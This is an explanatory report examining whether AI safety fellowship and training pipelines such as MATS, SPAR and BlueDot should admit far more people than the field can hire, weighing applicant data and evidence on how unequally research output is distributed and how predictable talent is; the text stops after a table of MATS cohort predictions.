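# Searching for Exceptional Researchers as a Reason for Oversized AI Safety Pipelines

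## AI safety pipelines and the case for making them larger than the job market

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including people losing control of them. Much of it is technical. Researchers study what goes on inside trained models, test models for dangerous abilities, and look for training methods that reliably produce the behaviour developers intended. AI governance, the other main branch, deals with laws, standards and institutions. The field has grown quickly, from a few dozen people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact.

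A good part of that growth comes from deliberate recruitment. Charities and funders have built a pipeline of outreach, courses, fellowships and first jobs through which people enter AI safety work, and they spend heavily on it. The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its capacity-building team now works mostly on AI and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Team member Asya Bergal reports this figure in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published in Multiplier, a newsletter by the funder's AI grantmaking staff.

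The pipeline now attracts far more junior people than the field can supervise or hire. Critics consider this wasteful, both for the people who prepare for jobs they never get and for the fields they might have worked in instead. One reply, the search argument, is that most of the value of research comes from a few people who are hard to spot in advance, so a wide intake is worthwhile even if most entrants never find a job in the field. This argument is easy to confuse with other reasons for favouring large training programmes, and it depends on several claims that could each be false.

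### Routes into the field

People tend to discover AI safety through a book, a video, a friend or a student group. The next steps for aspiring researchers have become fairly standard. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two non-profits that train people for the field, listed them as BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and MATS, followed by a junior and eventually a senior research post.

BlueDot Impact's introductory online courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and according to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. ARENA is a bootcamp in the machine-learning engineering that much safety research requires. SPAR, which Kairos runs, pairs participants with researchers who supervise their projects remotely. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) requires much more time than these programs and provides more support. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS (2026)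 offers twelve weeks of supervised research, mainly in Berkeley or London, with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and a computing budget. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from research groups such as Redwood Research.

More than twenty research fellowships of this general kind now exist. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 forum post, sorts dozens of programmes by how ready an applicant should be, from hackathons and reading groups open to anyone to competitive, usually full-time fellowships like MATS. Many people skip steps. Adam Kaufman, one of the researchers whose careers Bergal describes, joined a reading group at Harvard, met Redwood's chief executive at a student retreat, did MATS at Redwood, and took time off from university to stay there.

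### Applicants, entrants, fellows and placed researchers

Whether the pipeline is too large depends on whom one counts. A great many people apply, and each spends hours or days filling in a form and perhaps sitting a test. The best-documented case is the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, covered in *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), one of a set of analyses MATS published of its own selection process.

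| Stage of MATS selection, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by research groups | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one research group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Language models first screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the rest against written criteria. The remaining applications then went to the research groups whose mentors would supervise the fellows. As a result, 1,399 applicants, 64% of the total, were eliminated before mentors reviewed anyone. MATS says it intentionally let a large pool through the first screen and used the scores to reduce it to a size that mentors could read.

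Applications have risen steeply since 2025. The previous MATS cohort drew 1,296 completed applications, as MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) records, so the summer 2026 total was about 70% higher. SPAR's growth is more striking. Later in 2026, Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications for a single round, against 2,400 six months earlier, for what it expected to be well over 500 places. A lot of the extra applications looked weaker, though the number of strong ones rose too. Other programmes are more selective than either. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, and the Pivotal fellowship puts its own rate at roughly 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*

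Adding these totals would be a mistake because one person may apply to several programmes and reapply in the next round. The totals also don't show much harm, since someone rejected by three fellowships has lost perhaps a week or two.

Committed entrants, who spend months or more preparing for an AI safety career whether or not any programme admits them, have more at stake. Kairos has noticed more people taking large risks to enter the field. Some drop out of university to start AI safety work directly, and others leave well-paid jobs in other industries to learn the necessary skills quickly. Nobody appears to count committed entrants, which is a pity because they bear most of the hardship the pipeline causes.

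Fellows, the people whom supervised research programmes admit for some weeks or months, are easier to count. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation expected around twenty research programmes to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, and programmes for people who would manage, communicate or organise to train only about 300. No later total seems to have replaced that estimate, but the programmes it covers have kept growing. SPAR has expanded, and MATS ran its first autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026).

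A placed researcher has sustained paid work on AI safety, and an unplaced entrant has looked for such work without getting it. Programmes measure placement in different ways. MATS reports on its website that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. When Kairos searched for its former participants, it used a stricter test, counting only those with full-time posts at organisations it regards as committed to the mission. It found around 80 people across all its programmes since 2024. The two figures are hard to compare because the MATS figure is a share of the alumni of one very selective fellowship, while the Kairos figure is a head count across programmes that include beginners, some of them still students.

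With these groups separated, "oversized" can be defined exactly. A pipeline is oversized when it produces more committed entrants than the field can place. Rejecting 94% of applicants does not make it oversized, since any popular employer does much the same. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the field already has a few thousand researchers, so giving every 2026 fellow a lasting research post would require the field to grow by roughly half in a year, and then to repeat that growth for the next cohort. This estimate overstates the gap in some ways, because someone who moves from SPAR to MATS within the year may be counted twice and some fellows return to unfinished degrees. But it also leaves out committed entrants who never won a fellowship.

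Employers have trouble finding senior researchers and people who can run organisations, but there are more junior researchers than jobs for them. The case for an oversized pipeline is therefore mostly a case for having a surplus of junior people who want to do research.

### Five premises

According to the search argument, the surplus is justified because it is needed to find a few exceptional researchers, meaning people who contribute many times as much as the typical researcher in the field. No published defence seems to set out the whole argument, so the version below is reconstructed from the parts that different people rely on.

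1. A few people produce most of the value of research.
2. Selectors cannot pick those people out cheaply beforehand, but supervisors can recognise them at work.
3. A wider intake brings in some of them who would not have come otherwise.
4. The field can supervise enough newcomers to find them, and can use the ones it finds.
5. The gain exceeds the cost to everyone else.

The first premise is that researchers' contributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total. If good researchers were all roughly as good as each other, the next candidate could replace anyone the field missed, so there would be little reason to search for exceptional people. 80,000 Hours says in general terms that talent is often heavy-tailed, that top performers are considerably more productive than their peers, and that the field therefore gains disproportionately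 when highly skilled people join. Kairos assumes "heavy-tailed returns to talent" in its methods and concentrates on roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants.

Even if researchers' contributions are heavy-tailed, the tail may not be heavy enough to justify a very wide search. A heavy tail also doesn't determine how to search. 80,000 Hours concludes from it that the field needs excellent recruiters who can compete with AI companies for talent, but recruiters could follow that advice by courting fifty people who have already shown unusual ability, without opening a mass programme.

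The second premise separates those two strategies. It holds that supervisors can judge people better from their work than selectors can from their applications. If selectors could identify exceptional people from an application form, programmes could invite only those people. And if supervisors couldn't identify them after months of research either, there would be no point in trying people out.

There is some evidence that applications are a limited guide to how well researchers will do. MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explains at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later evaluations of fellows. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, told Bergal that he had applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations before joining its pilot programme. This is weak evidence, since it is one anecdote and Kidd became known for running a programme rather than for research.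 It is less clear that a programme can reliably identify the most promising researchers. In 2023 MATS wrote that it is sometimes hard to tell truly promising researchers apart even after two months of working with them, and gave this as a reason for offering some fellows a four-month extension.

The second premise also implies that the pipeline has to be wide in its trial places, the supervised positions, such as fellowships, in which others can observe someone's research ability at work. A programme that doubles its applications but keeps the same number of places has to rely more on screening people on paper, which is unreliable according to the argument.

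The third premise is that a wider pipeline finds exceptional researchers whom a narrower one would miss. Someone with great ability and a strong interest in AI may well find the field without a campaign, and such people don't count in favour of the wider pipeline because a narrower one would have caught them too. MATS appeals to this premise in its winter 2027 call, where it says that it explicitly looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook and welcomes technical researchers who have no machine learning experience but can show strong reasoning and research potential.

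The fourth premise concerns capacity. Every trial place takes time from experienced researchers, who are scarce. An exceptional newcomer then needs a post, or the money to start something, soon enough to matter. Encouragingly, Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants will take five to nine months to have an impact, down from its earlier assumption of one to three years. However, Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work, which would shorten the period in which a newly found researcher is especially valuable. They already see smaller returns from additional researchers, especially outside the top 10% of research talent, which is consistent with the first premise but discouraging for other candidates.

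The fifth premise covers people who never appear in a programme's results. Unplaced entrants lose months or years, and supervisors lose research time. Other fields lose people who would have worked in them, which this report will call displacement. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that recruiters can draw someone away from more valuable work, but judges such cases significantly rarer than the good outcomes. A reader who commented on Bergal's essay in Multiplier asked why somebody with long experience in public health should work on AI safety at all. Another reader answered that two doctors with strong public-health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk, which may be true but doesn't account for what public health lost when they left.

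A person can find each of these premises fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because shortfalls in each one multiply. If supervisors recognise half of the exceptional people who pass through trial places, and the field can employ half of those it recognises, three quarters of the hoped-for value is lost, even before counting any downsides.

### Two other defences of large programmes

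Bergal's own case rests on the simpler multiplier argument. If you take a little time from your own research to persuade an equally talented friend to do research for the rest of their life, and you succeed, you nearly double your contribution. She adds that this depends on how good your own research would have been and how easily people as talented as you can be persuaded, and she cites survey evidence on the second point.

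Simple arithmetic shows why the argument is attractive. If an ordinary research career has a value of 1, a recruiter who gives up a fraction *f* of such a career loses *f*. With probability *p*, the recruiter brings in an equally valuable researcher whose other work would have been worth *w*, so the expected gain is *p*(1 − *w*). Recruiting is worthwhile if this gain is greater than *f*. For one year out of forty, *f* is 0.025, so a one-in-twenty chance of success is enough if the recruit's other work would have been worth less than half a research career. 80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for BlueDot. If BlueDot's courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people now in AI safety jobs around 10% more likely to enter the field, they produced the equivalent of almost 100 careers, or about fourteen for each of BlueDot's seven staff.

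The multiplier argument does not require a heavy tail, because its calculation works even if all researchers are equally good. The calculation counts only people who end up in jobs and leaves out the other 6,000 or so whom BlueDot reached. The argument therefore stops supporting more recruitment once the jobs are filled. If the field has 500 posts and 500 suitable people to fill them, recruiting another 500 of the same quality adds nothing, however little it costs. The multiplier is a good argument for recruiting up to the size of the job market. Recruiting more people than that requires another reason, such as the hope that one of them will be much better than the existing candidates.

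The training argument is that programmes are worth having because they make researchers better, or make them good sooner. This can justify training somewhat more people than there are jobs, since those who leave for a university or a company may still do relevant research there, or come back later. But it only supports adding places, because rejected applicants get no training and a large number of applications doesn't help the fellows.

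A program can pass one of these tests without passing the others. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people who would all have found AI safety jobs without it, and ten weeks of good supervision make each of them 20% more productive. The field gains the equivalent of twenty researchers, so the fellowship easily passes the training test. But it doesn't support the multiplier argument or the search argument, because it neither recruited nor discovered anyone.

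In a different case, the supervision improves nobody, and 95 of the 100 fellows leave the field. The other five take posts that would otherwise have gone to five ordinary researchers. Four of them are also ordinary, but the fifth does the work of 50 and would have become an actuary without the fellowship. The training has added nothing, and there is no gain under the multiplier argument because the field employs no more people than before. The search has still added the equivalent of 49 researchers, minus whatever the 95 lost and whatever the fifth would have contributed as an actuary.

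The first fellowship in this example has a placement rate of 100% and the second 5%. So placement rates, the figures that programmes most often publish, are a poor guide to whether a search is working. A high rate may mean that a programme admits people who were likely to find jobs anyway. A low rate is expected under the search argument, but a useless programme would also have one. Anyone defending a programme with a low rate therefore needs independent evidence that it finds exceptional researchers.

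### How MATS answered its critics in 2023

The three arguments often appear together. In 2023 several people accused AI safety programmes of growing the field too fast. One criticism was that the programmes produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs or training places. MATS responded in a post called *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*.

MATS replied in part that the number of jobs is not fixed. Three alumni had already started teams or organisations that hired others, among them Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and MATS expected more employers and funders to arrive. This is premise four, with the addition that an exceptional researcher may create jobs as well as fill one. MATS also said that two months can be too short to identify promising researchers, which is part of the search argument. It then said that it probably did more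 good by accelerating researchers than the immediate hiring of its alumni would suggest, and that people who returned to academia or industry still counted as successes if they did more relevant work or gained skills for later. MATS seems to have put most weight on these last two arguments, which are about training.

Another criticism was that the programme might increase the number of people building more capable AI. MATS answered that most of its fellows would have worked in AI regardless, since the median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. If so, the programme drew few people away from distant fields, at least among those it admitted. MATS also pointed to its deliberate barriers to entry. It paid significantly less than an industry internship, expected applicants to already know the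 material of an introductory course, and advertised mainly by word of mouth and through channels that people interested in AI safety already used.

So the programme that MATS defended in 2023 was fairly narrow. Its summer 2026 cohort drew 2,203 applicants, and its latest call invites people from well outside machine learning. As MATS recruits more widely, it relies more on the search argument and can less safely assume that its recruits were heading for AI anyway. The 2023 reply also dealt almost entirely with people who had been through the programme. It left out those who prepare for months and never get in, the group that wider recruitment enlarges most.

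## How unequally research output is distributed

The search argument starts from the claim that a few people produce most of the value of research. Nobody can measure that value directly, so the evidence comes from counts of things like papers, citations, grants and prizes. In nearly all of these counts, some people are well ahead of the rest, but the size of their lead varies enormously from one count to another.

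### The share of the top 1%

A simple measure of a distribution's tail is the share of total output that comes from the most productive 1% of people. If everyone produced the same amount, that share would be 1%.

Many measures of output roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, σ, measures how widely output varies between people. Someone one standard deviation above the median produces 1.35 times as much as the median person when σ is 0.3, and 2.7 times as much when σ is 1.

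On any bell curve, the top 1% begins 2.326 standard deviations above the middle. To find this group's share of output, weight each person by what they produce. For a log-normal distribution, this weighting keeps the shape of the bell curve and moves it σ standard deviations to the right. The share that lies beyond the cutoff is therefore

share of the top 1% = 1 − Φ(2.326 − σ)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

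| Spread σ | Share of the top 1% | Output at the 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 2 |
| 1 | 9% | 10 |
| 2 | 37% | 105 |

All three of these distributions are heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, because the tail of any log-normal distribution eventually falls more slowly than an exponential one. But in the first row, a person at the 99th percentile produces only twice as much as the median person. The right half of a bell curve, which is thin-tailed by the same definition, gives its top 1% a larger share of the total (3.6%) than the first row does. So the claim that research talent is heavy-tailed is, by itself, very little help in deciding whether to search for it.

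In their 2021 review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd advise readers to ask how heavy a tail is rather than whether it is heavy. Daniel works at Coefficient Giving and Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, so both are close to the organisations that fund and promote the pipeline. They say the work made them a little less confident that very heavy tails are widespread in performance that is predictable beforehand.

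The formula also shows that the first premise, taken literally, is a strong claim. For the top 1% to produce half of all output, σ has to be 2.33, and the least productive member of that group then produces more than 220 times as much as the median person. For the top 10% to produce half, σ only has to be 1.28, and the group's least productive member produces about five times the median.

### A long argument about the shape of the tail

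In a classic 1926 study, Alfred Lotka counted publications per author, using an index of chemistry publications and a historical table of discoveries in physics. The number of authors with *n* publications was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one publication, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Around 60% of authors had only one.

Lotka's formula is a power law, so its tail is eventually heavier than that of any log-normal. It has no built-in upper limit on papers per author, so the top authors' share of papers depends on the limit chosen. The formula gives the top 1% of authors about 19% of all papers if no author can write more than 100, and about 38% if the limit is 1,000. Extrapolations from a power law therefore depend heavily on the part of the curve with the fewest people.

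The best-known modern claim that individual performance follows a power law comes from *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012), which examined 198 samples containing 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Its largest study counted the articles that 490,185 researchers in 54 academic fields had published in the five leading journals of their field between January 2000 and June 2009. A power law fitted the counts better than a normal distribution in all 54 fields. The measure of misfit averaged 23,888 for the power law and more than 44 trillion for the normal distribution.

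Their data don't support that conclusion, although they do rule out the bell curve for these counts. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the power law only with the bell curve, which was never likely to fit. Researchers entered the sample only if they had at least one article in a leading journal, and the average was just under two. A symmetrical curve centred near two can't fit counts that start at one and include a few very large values. Log-normal and exponential curves, which they didn't test, might have fitted as well as the power law or better.

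Their way of choosing people causes a further problem, because a sample of successful people is poor evidence about the shape of ability in the population they came from. The blog post *normal density is not fractal* (2012) illustrates this with athletes. Suppose that athletic ability follows a bell curve and that only people more than two standard deviations above average turn professional. About 73% of the professionals will then be within half a standard deviation of the cutoff, 21% in the next half, and 6% beyond that. A plot of this group alone falls steeply and has a long tail, even though ability in the whole population follows a bell curve. One reader replied that the cutoff probably differs from person to person, in which case the professionals might look closer to a bell curve again, but the sample would be poor evidence either way.

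Five years later, Aguinis helped overturn the earlier conclusion. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared seven candidate distributions across 229 samples and found that a pure power law was likely the best description of only five. Their results for the same 54 research fields were as follows.

| Likely best description | Research fields |
|---|---|
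| Power law with an exponential cutoff | 34, including computer science and economics |
| Log-normal | 9, including mathematics and statistics |
| Pure power law | 3 (physics, demography, international relations) |
| Exponential | 1 (history) |
| Undetermined | 7 |

A power law with an exponential cutoff behaves like a power law at first and then falls faster, so very large outliers are much rarer. These labels are less certain than they look, because Joo and colleagues couldn't settle on one shape for 59% of the 229 samples by comparing fit alone. They decided most of these with tie-breaking rules that favour simpler and less flexible shapes. But on simulated data, the full procedure picked the right shape 91% of the time, compared with 58% without the last rule.

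The most recent study in this debate is *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, npj Complexity, 2026). It covers 524 biology faculty with awards from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,323 computer science faculty with awards from the National Science Foundation, as well as Second World War fighter pilots, Olympic swimmers and Olympic fencers. The median biologist had 16 awards by the paper's count, and the most successful had 213. For the computer scientists, the median was 8 and the maximum 79. In both groups, a log-normal curve best described roughly the top 80% of grantees, and a power law fitted badly.

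The two studies agree that a pure power law is usually wrong, but they don't agree on which curve is right. A power law with a cutoff did best in the comparison by Joo and colleagues, but Zhukov and colleagues didn't test it. The averages and standard deviations that Zhukov and colleagues report can also be used to estimate a rough top share. If the log-normal shape held for everyone in their sample, the top 1% would have about 7% of the grant awards in biology and 5% in computer science. Grants are an odd measure of output, though, because they record what review panels chose to fund before anyone knew how the research would turn out.

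### How much the top 1% produce

The search argument depends less on the exact shape of the distribution than on the share of total output that the top people produce. Daniel and Todd collected these shares for many fields, and a selection shows that they vary widely.

| What is counted | Share of the top 1% | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Value of companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | over 80% | – |
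| Weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list | 46% | 26 |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, split between co-authors | 26% | 16 |
| Citations over a long career in physics | 7.2% | 7.5 |
| Papers over a long career in physics | 4.0% | 3.8 |
| Output in jobs such as cook | about 1.8% | 1.7 |

The last share is a recalculation. Daniel and Todd give 3.7% for jobs of medium complexity, such as cook, and 3.0% for simpler jobs, such as mail carrier. But they also report how much output varies in those jobs, and in a normal distribution with that much variation, the top 1% would produce only about 1.8% and 1.5% of the output. Their published figures seem to be twice what they should be. This matters a little because they use the 3.7% to argue that a thin-tailed job and a heavy-tailed one can be nearly the same in practice. With the lower figure, output varies noticeably more among scientists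 than among cooks.

The two rows on careers in physics are the most relevant to research, and they come from a model. Sinatra and colleagues fitted the model in 2016 to 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least twenty years, and Daniel obtained the citation figure by simulating scientists from it. In the model, the top 1% of physicists receive 7% of the citations, the top tenth receive about a third, and the top fifth receive half. An average member of the top 1% therefore receives about seven times as many citations as the average physicist. That difference is big enough to matter to any employer, but it is far from a few people producing most of the value.

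The *Nature* figure is much higher, partly because it covers a different group, scientists who already had roughly above-average citations for papers in one of the most competitive journals. Daniel and Todd find that tails tend to be heavier in groups that have already passed a demanding selection, perhaps because success has had more time to build on itself. This might suggest that fellows at a very selective programme would differ from each other even more than scientists in general. But Joo and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Beck, Beatty and Sackett that is evidence against this. Publication counts among untenured psychologists in research-oriented departments roughly followed a bell curve. Such departments tend to dismiss people who publish too little, which removes the bottom of the distribution and leaves those who remain more alike.

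The top share also depends on whether the group includes people who produce nothing. Suppose that only one entrant in five becomes a researcher, and that the researchers' citations are distributed like the physicists'. The top 1% of entrants are then the top 5% of researchers, who receive 22% of citations, compared with 7% for the top 1% of researchers. A defender of a wide pipeline could make the tail look three times as heavy by counting all entrants, even though the researchers are the same, so anyone who cites a top share in AI safety has to say which people it covers.

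### What makes a tail heavy

Searching for top researchers helps a field if the heavy tail in research output comes from exceptional people, but the field may gain little from the search if the tail comes from good positions or good luck.

The explanation most favourable to the search argument is that research depends on many abilities whose effects multiply. William Shockley, a physicist and co-inventor of the transistor, suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper takes eight abilities, including thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and writing adequately. Someone who is 25% better than a colleague at each of the eight would be about six times as productive, because 1.25⁸ is roughly 6. If the effects added instead, the same person would be only 25% more productive.

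Shockley called this speculation, and multiplying abilities doesn't guarantee a long tail. The same 25% advantage in each of only two abilities raises output by a factor of less than 1.6. Daniel and Todd mention several analyses of ordinary jobs, including a recent meta-analysis, in which adding people's traits predicted performance better than multiplying them. Few of those studies cover research, so it is unclear whether the finding applies there.

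Tasks in which every step must succeed have a similar effect. The economist Michael Kremer described them in 1993 in his O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the Challenger space shuttle. If a project has twenty steps, a team that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of its projects, more than twice the 36% finished by a team that gets each step right 95% of the time. Kremer's theory implies that the most able people gain from working together, since one weak colleague can ruin everyone's work. This makes individual records hard to interpret, because a researcher with an outstanding list of publications may be outstanding or may have very reliable colleagues.

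A less encouraging explanation is cumulative advantage, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Early success brings money, collaborators and attention, which bring more success. In 2016 Joo and three colleagues, including Aguinis and O'Boyle, looked for signs of this in 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people. Power laws were more likely in complex jobs and in jobs with a lot of autonomy, and research fits both descriptions. The group expected this pattern because such jobs let people build on early gains. But these jobs also give people more room to show their ability, so the pattern is weak evidence for cumulative advantage in particular.

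The NIH data contain something closer to a natural experiment, because Congress doubled the agency's budget in the years when one group of biologists was starting out. This group, which won its first awards between 1996 and 2000, was the only one whose tail looked thinner than log-normal, and the tails of later groups were log-normal again. Zhukov and colleagues think that easier funding made success in one round matter less for the next. The difference in fit was small and comes from a single group of 228 people. But if this explanation is right, some of the inequality among researchers depends on how scarce money is, and a funder could change it without finding new researchers.

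Luck alone can produce a heavy tail, as in a lottery, where winnings are extremely unequal even though every ticket has the same chance. In the physics model, the number of citations a paper receives is the product of its author's "ability factor", which stays constant over a career, and a luck factor, which changes with every paper. The top 1% of physicists have only 3.1% of the total ability factor, while the luckiest 1% of papers account for 8.7% of the total luck. Luck averages out over a long career, so most of the differences in career citations come from the number of papers and the ability factor. Over a junior researcher's two or three papers, it averages out much less. Even selectors who knew everyone's ability factor exactly would see a much lighter tail in ability than in citations.

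Both research groups try to tell these explanations apart by the shape of the curve. Joo and colleagues take exponential tails and cutoffs as a sign that some people accumulate output at a faster steady rate, and Zhukov and colleagues take log-normal tails as a sign that skill has had a fair chance to accumulate. But many chance factors multiplied together also produce a log-normal curve, so that shape can't show that skill was responsible.

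### Credit is more unequal than contribution

Another objection is that researchers' contributions are not very unequal, even though citations and prizes are. When several papers make a similar point, people tend to cite the one they have heard of, and then more people hear of it. The second-best paper may be almost as good but receive a tenth of the attention. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a short version of the review, concedes that citations could be heavy-tailed for this reason even if scientific ability is not.

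Citations can also overstate a contribution because someone else might have made the discovery soon afterwards. Suppose that a result is useful for twenty years and that another group would have published it one year later. The first group gets most of the citations, but it gave the world only one extra year of the result, or about a twentieth of its value. Although a prize committee has no reason to subtract the other nineteen years, anyone deciding how much to spend on finding such researchers does.

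This objection seems to justify discounting citation counts heavily wherever many groups work on the same well-defined problem. The discount is smaller if a result is useful only for a short time, as it would be if AI soon automated safety research. If a result matters only for the three years before that happens, getting it one year earlier is worth a third of its value.

A defender of the search argument can also reply that the most valuable people don't compete on well-defined problems. When someone chooses a promising research direction that everyone else has overlooked, there may be nobody else about to do the same. Someone who founds an organisation creates jobs where other people do useful work, as the MATS alumni behind Apollo Research did. If the research or the organisation would otherwise have started ten years later or never, that person deserves most of the credit.

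Founders are probably the best case for a very heavy tail in AI safety, but that case rests more on plausibility than on data. The top 1% of Y Combinator's companies hold over 80% of the value, but this pattern may not carry over to founders of research organisations. It measures the output of whole teams, and a software company can sell the same product to any number of customers, while a research organisation usually has to hire more researchers to do twice as much. Founders may also be replaceable. If a funder has already decided to pay for a new organisation that tests AI models, two or three people may be capable of leading it.

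Choosing research directions and founding organisations can also do large-scale harm, which makes top researchers' shares of total output misleading. If one person contributes 20 of a field's 100 units of useful work, their share is 20%. If other people in the field then do 50 units of damage, the net total falls to 50 and that person's share rises to 40%, although their work is no better than before. In AI safety, the damage could come from people who go on to make AI more capable, so a search for exceptional researchers may find people who are unusually influential but not unusually helpful.

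### Borrowing the premise for AI safety

These figures come from studies of physicists, biologists, novelists, athletes and others, but not AI safety researchers. They can therefore support what 80,000 Hours and Kairos say about heavy-tailed talent only by analogy.

A better test would follow everyone who completed a fellowship in a given year and, after about five years, count each person's citations, divided among co-authors, and the organisations they had founded that still employed people. It would need to separate fellows' ideas from their mentors', since mentors often choose the problems fellows work on. It would still have the weaknesses of any count of credit.

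For now, any estimate of how heavy the tail is depends largely on which field one thinks AI safety resembles. The earlier search example involved a fellow who does the work of 50 ordinary researchers. If contributions were as unequal as citations in physics, and the log-normal curve held that far out, only about one researcher in 300,000 would be that productive. With a σ of 2, which gives the top 1% a share between those of the *Nature* authors and the bestselling novelists, the figure would be one in 40. A researcher who does the work of seven or eight ordinary ones is a much safer assumption, since about one physicist in a hundred reaches that level by citations.

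## Whether exceptional researchers can be recognised in advance

Even if a few researchers produce much more than the rest, a field can only search for them if somebody can identify them. The search argument's second premise is that selectors can't do this from applications with little effort, but supervisors can do it by watching people work, and the argument needs both claims to be true.

### Realised and predictable performance

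Lottery tickets turn out to be worth extremely unequal amounts, but nobody could have forecast beforehand that any one ticket would be worth more than another.

80,000 Hours uses this example to warn against reading too much into past records. People who hire or fund researchers care about future output, so a heavy tail that comes from luck is of little use to them. 80,000 Hours guesses that predictable performance is heavy-tailed in some important fields, including science, but less so than past output suggests.

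Buying more lottery tickets raises the chance of winning only if the buyer keeps each ticket until the draw. A defender of wide pipelines might compare researchers to tickets, but the comparison supports employing all of them long enough for their luck to show. That is a reason to create more jobs, not to try out many people and keep a few.

Most research lies somewhere between a lottery and a perfectly predictable contest. Suppose that output is log-normal with spread σ, and that a selector gives everyone a score. Selection accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between that score and later performance, measured here on a logarithmic scale. The average output of people with a given score then varies with a spread of only *r*σ, so the formula for the top 1% becomes

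share of output from the 1% with the highest scores = 1 − Φ(2.326 − *r*σ)

The table applies this to a tail like that of physicists' career citations and to a much heavier one.

| Selection accuracy *r* | Share of output, σ = 0.87 (like physicists' citations) | Share of output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 18% |
| 1 | 7% | 37% |

A selector with an accuracy of 0.5 misses most of the top performers. Under the heavier distribution, the most productive 1% of people account for 37% of output, but the 1% whom this selector ranks highest account for only 9%.

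### Why the search argument needs an intermediate case

The search argument works only if excellence is hard to predict from applications but recognisable in supervised work. Otherwise, either targeted recruitment would be enough or supervisors would miss the exceptional researchers a wide intake brought in. The value of a trial place depends on how much it improves the accuracy of the prediction. If a trial raises accuracy from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of output from the top-scoring 1% roughly doubles with the physicists' tail and more than quadruples with the heavier one.

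Noisier applications strengthen the case for trying people out, but many of the things that make an application misleading also make a trial misleading, so noise in selection is an awkward argument for defenders of oversized pipelines. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Lawrence Chan gives reasons to doubt both. Reviewers in the first round of Berkeley's AI doctoral admissions are expected to spend only about ten minutes on each application. Research taste, the ability to pick promising problems, is hard to see in beginners because almost everyone starts with poorly thought-out ideas. But people improve, and their performance in a research job also depends on their manager, their team and what else is going on in their lives.

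Beth Barnes's history, which she contributed to Chan's essay, shows how trials can mislead. Barnes had a highly unsuccessful research internship, and managers twice chose not to continue working with her. She later ran the project at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Chan was looking for encouraging stories, and the essay doesn't count the people whose supervisors had doubts and were right. But the search argument relies on supervised work to correct mistakes made in judging candidates on paper, and in Barnes's case the supervised work was itself misleading.

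### Predicting mentors' ratings at MATS

The most detailed evidence from AI safety is an analysis of MATS's selection process, dated May 2026. The website hosting it names no author or publisher, but the analysis draws on internal MATS records and recommends changes to the next selection round, so MATS or someone working for MATS almost certainly produced it. An AI agent probably wrote much of the text, since one note on data problems ends with "Saved to project memory". The analysis also mentions a software bug that was fixed before it could silently empty several columns of data. Its summaries sometimes disagree with its tables, which are more reliable.

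During the fellowship, mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well an application predicts the average of these ratings. The predictors include education, a coding test and counts of the applicant's skills. For cohorts 8 and 9, they also include reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

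A companion analysis, MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, examines only the coding test. It measures how well the test predicts admission by the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, which would be 50% if the test were useless.

| MATS cohort | Variation in ratings explained by application features | Chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one on the coding test | Correlation between coding test and ratings |
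|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8% | 71% | −0.11 |
| 8 | 34% | 70% | −0.18 |
| 9 | 26% | 78% | +0.02 |

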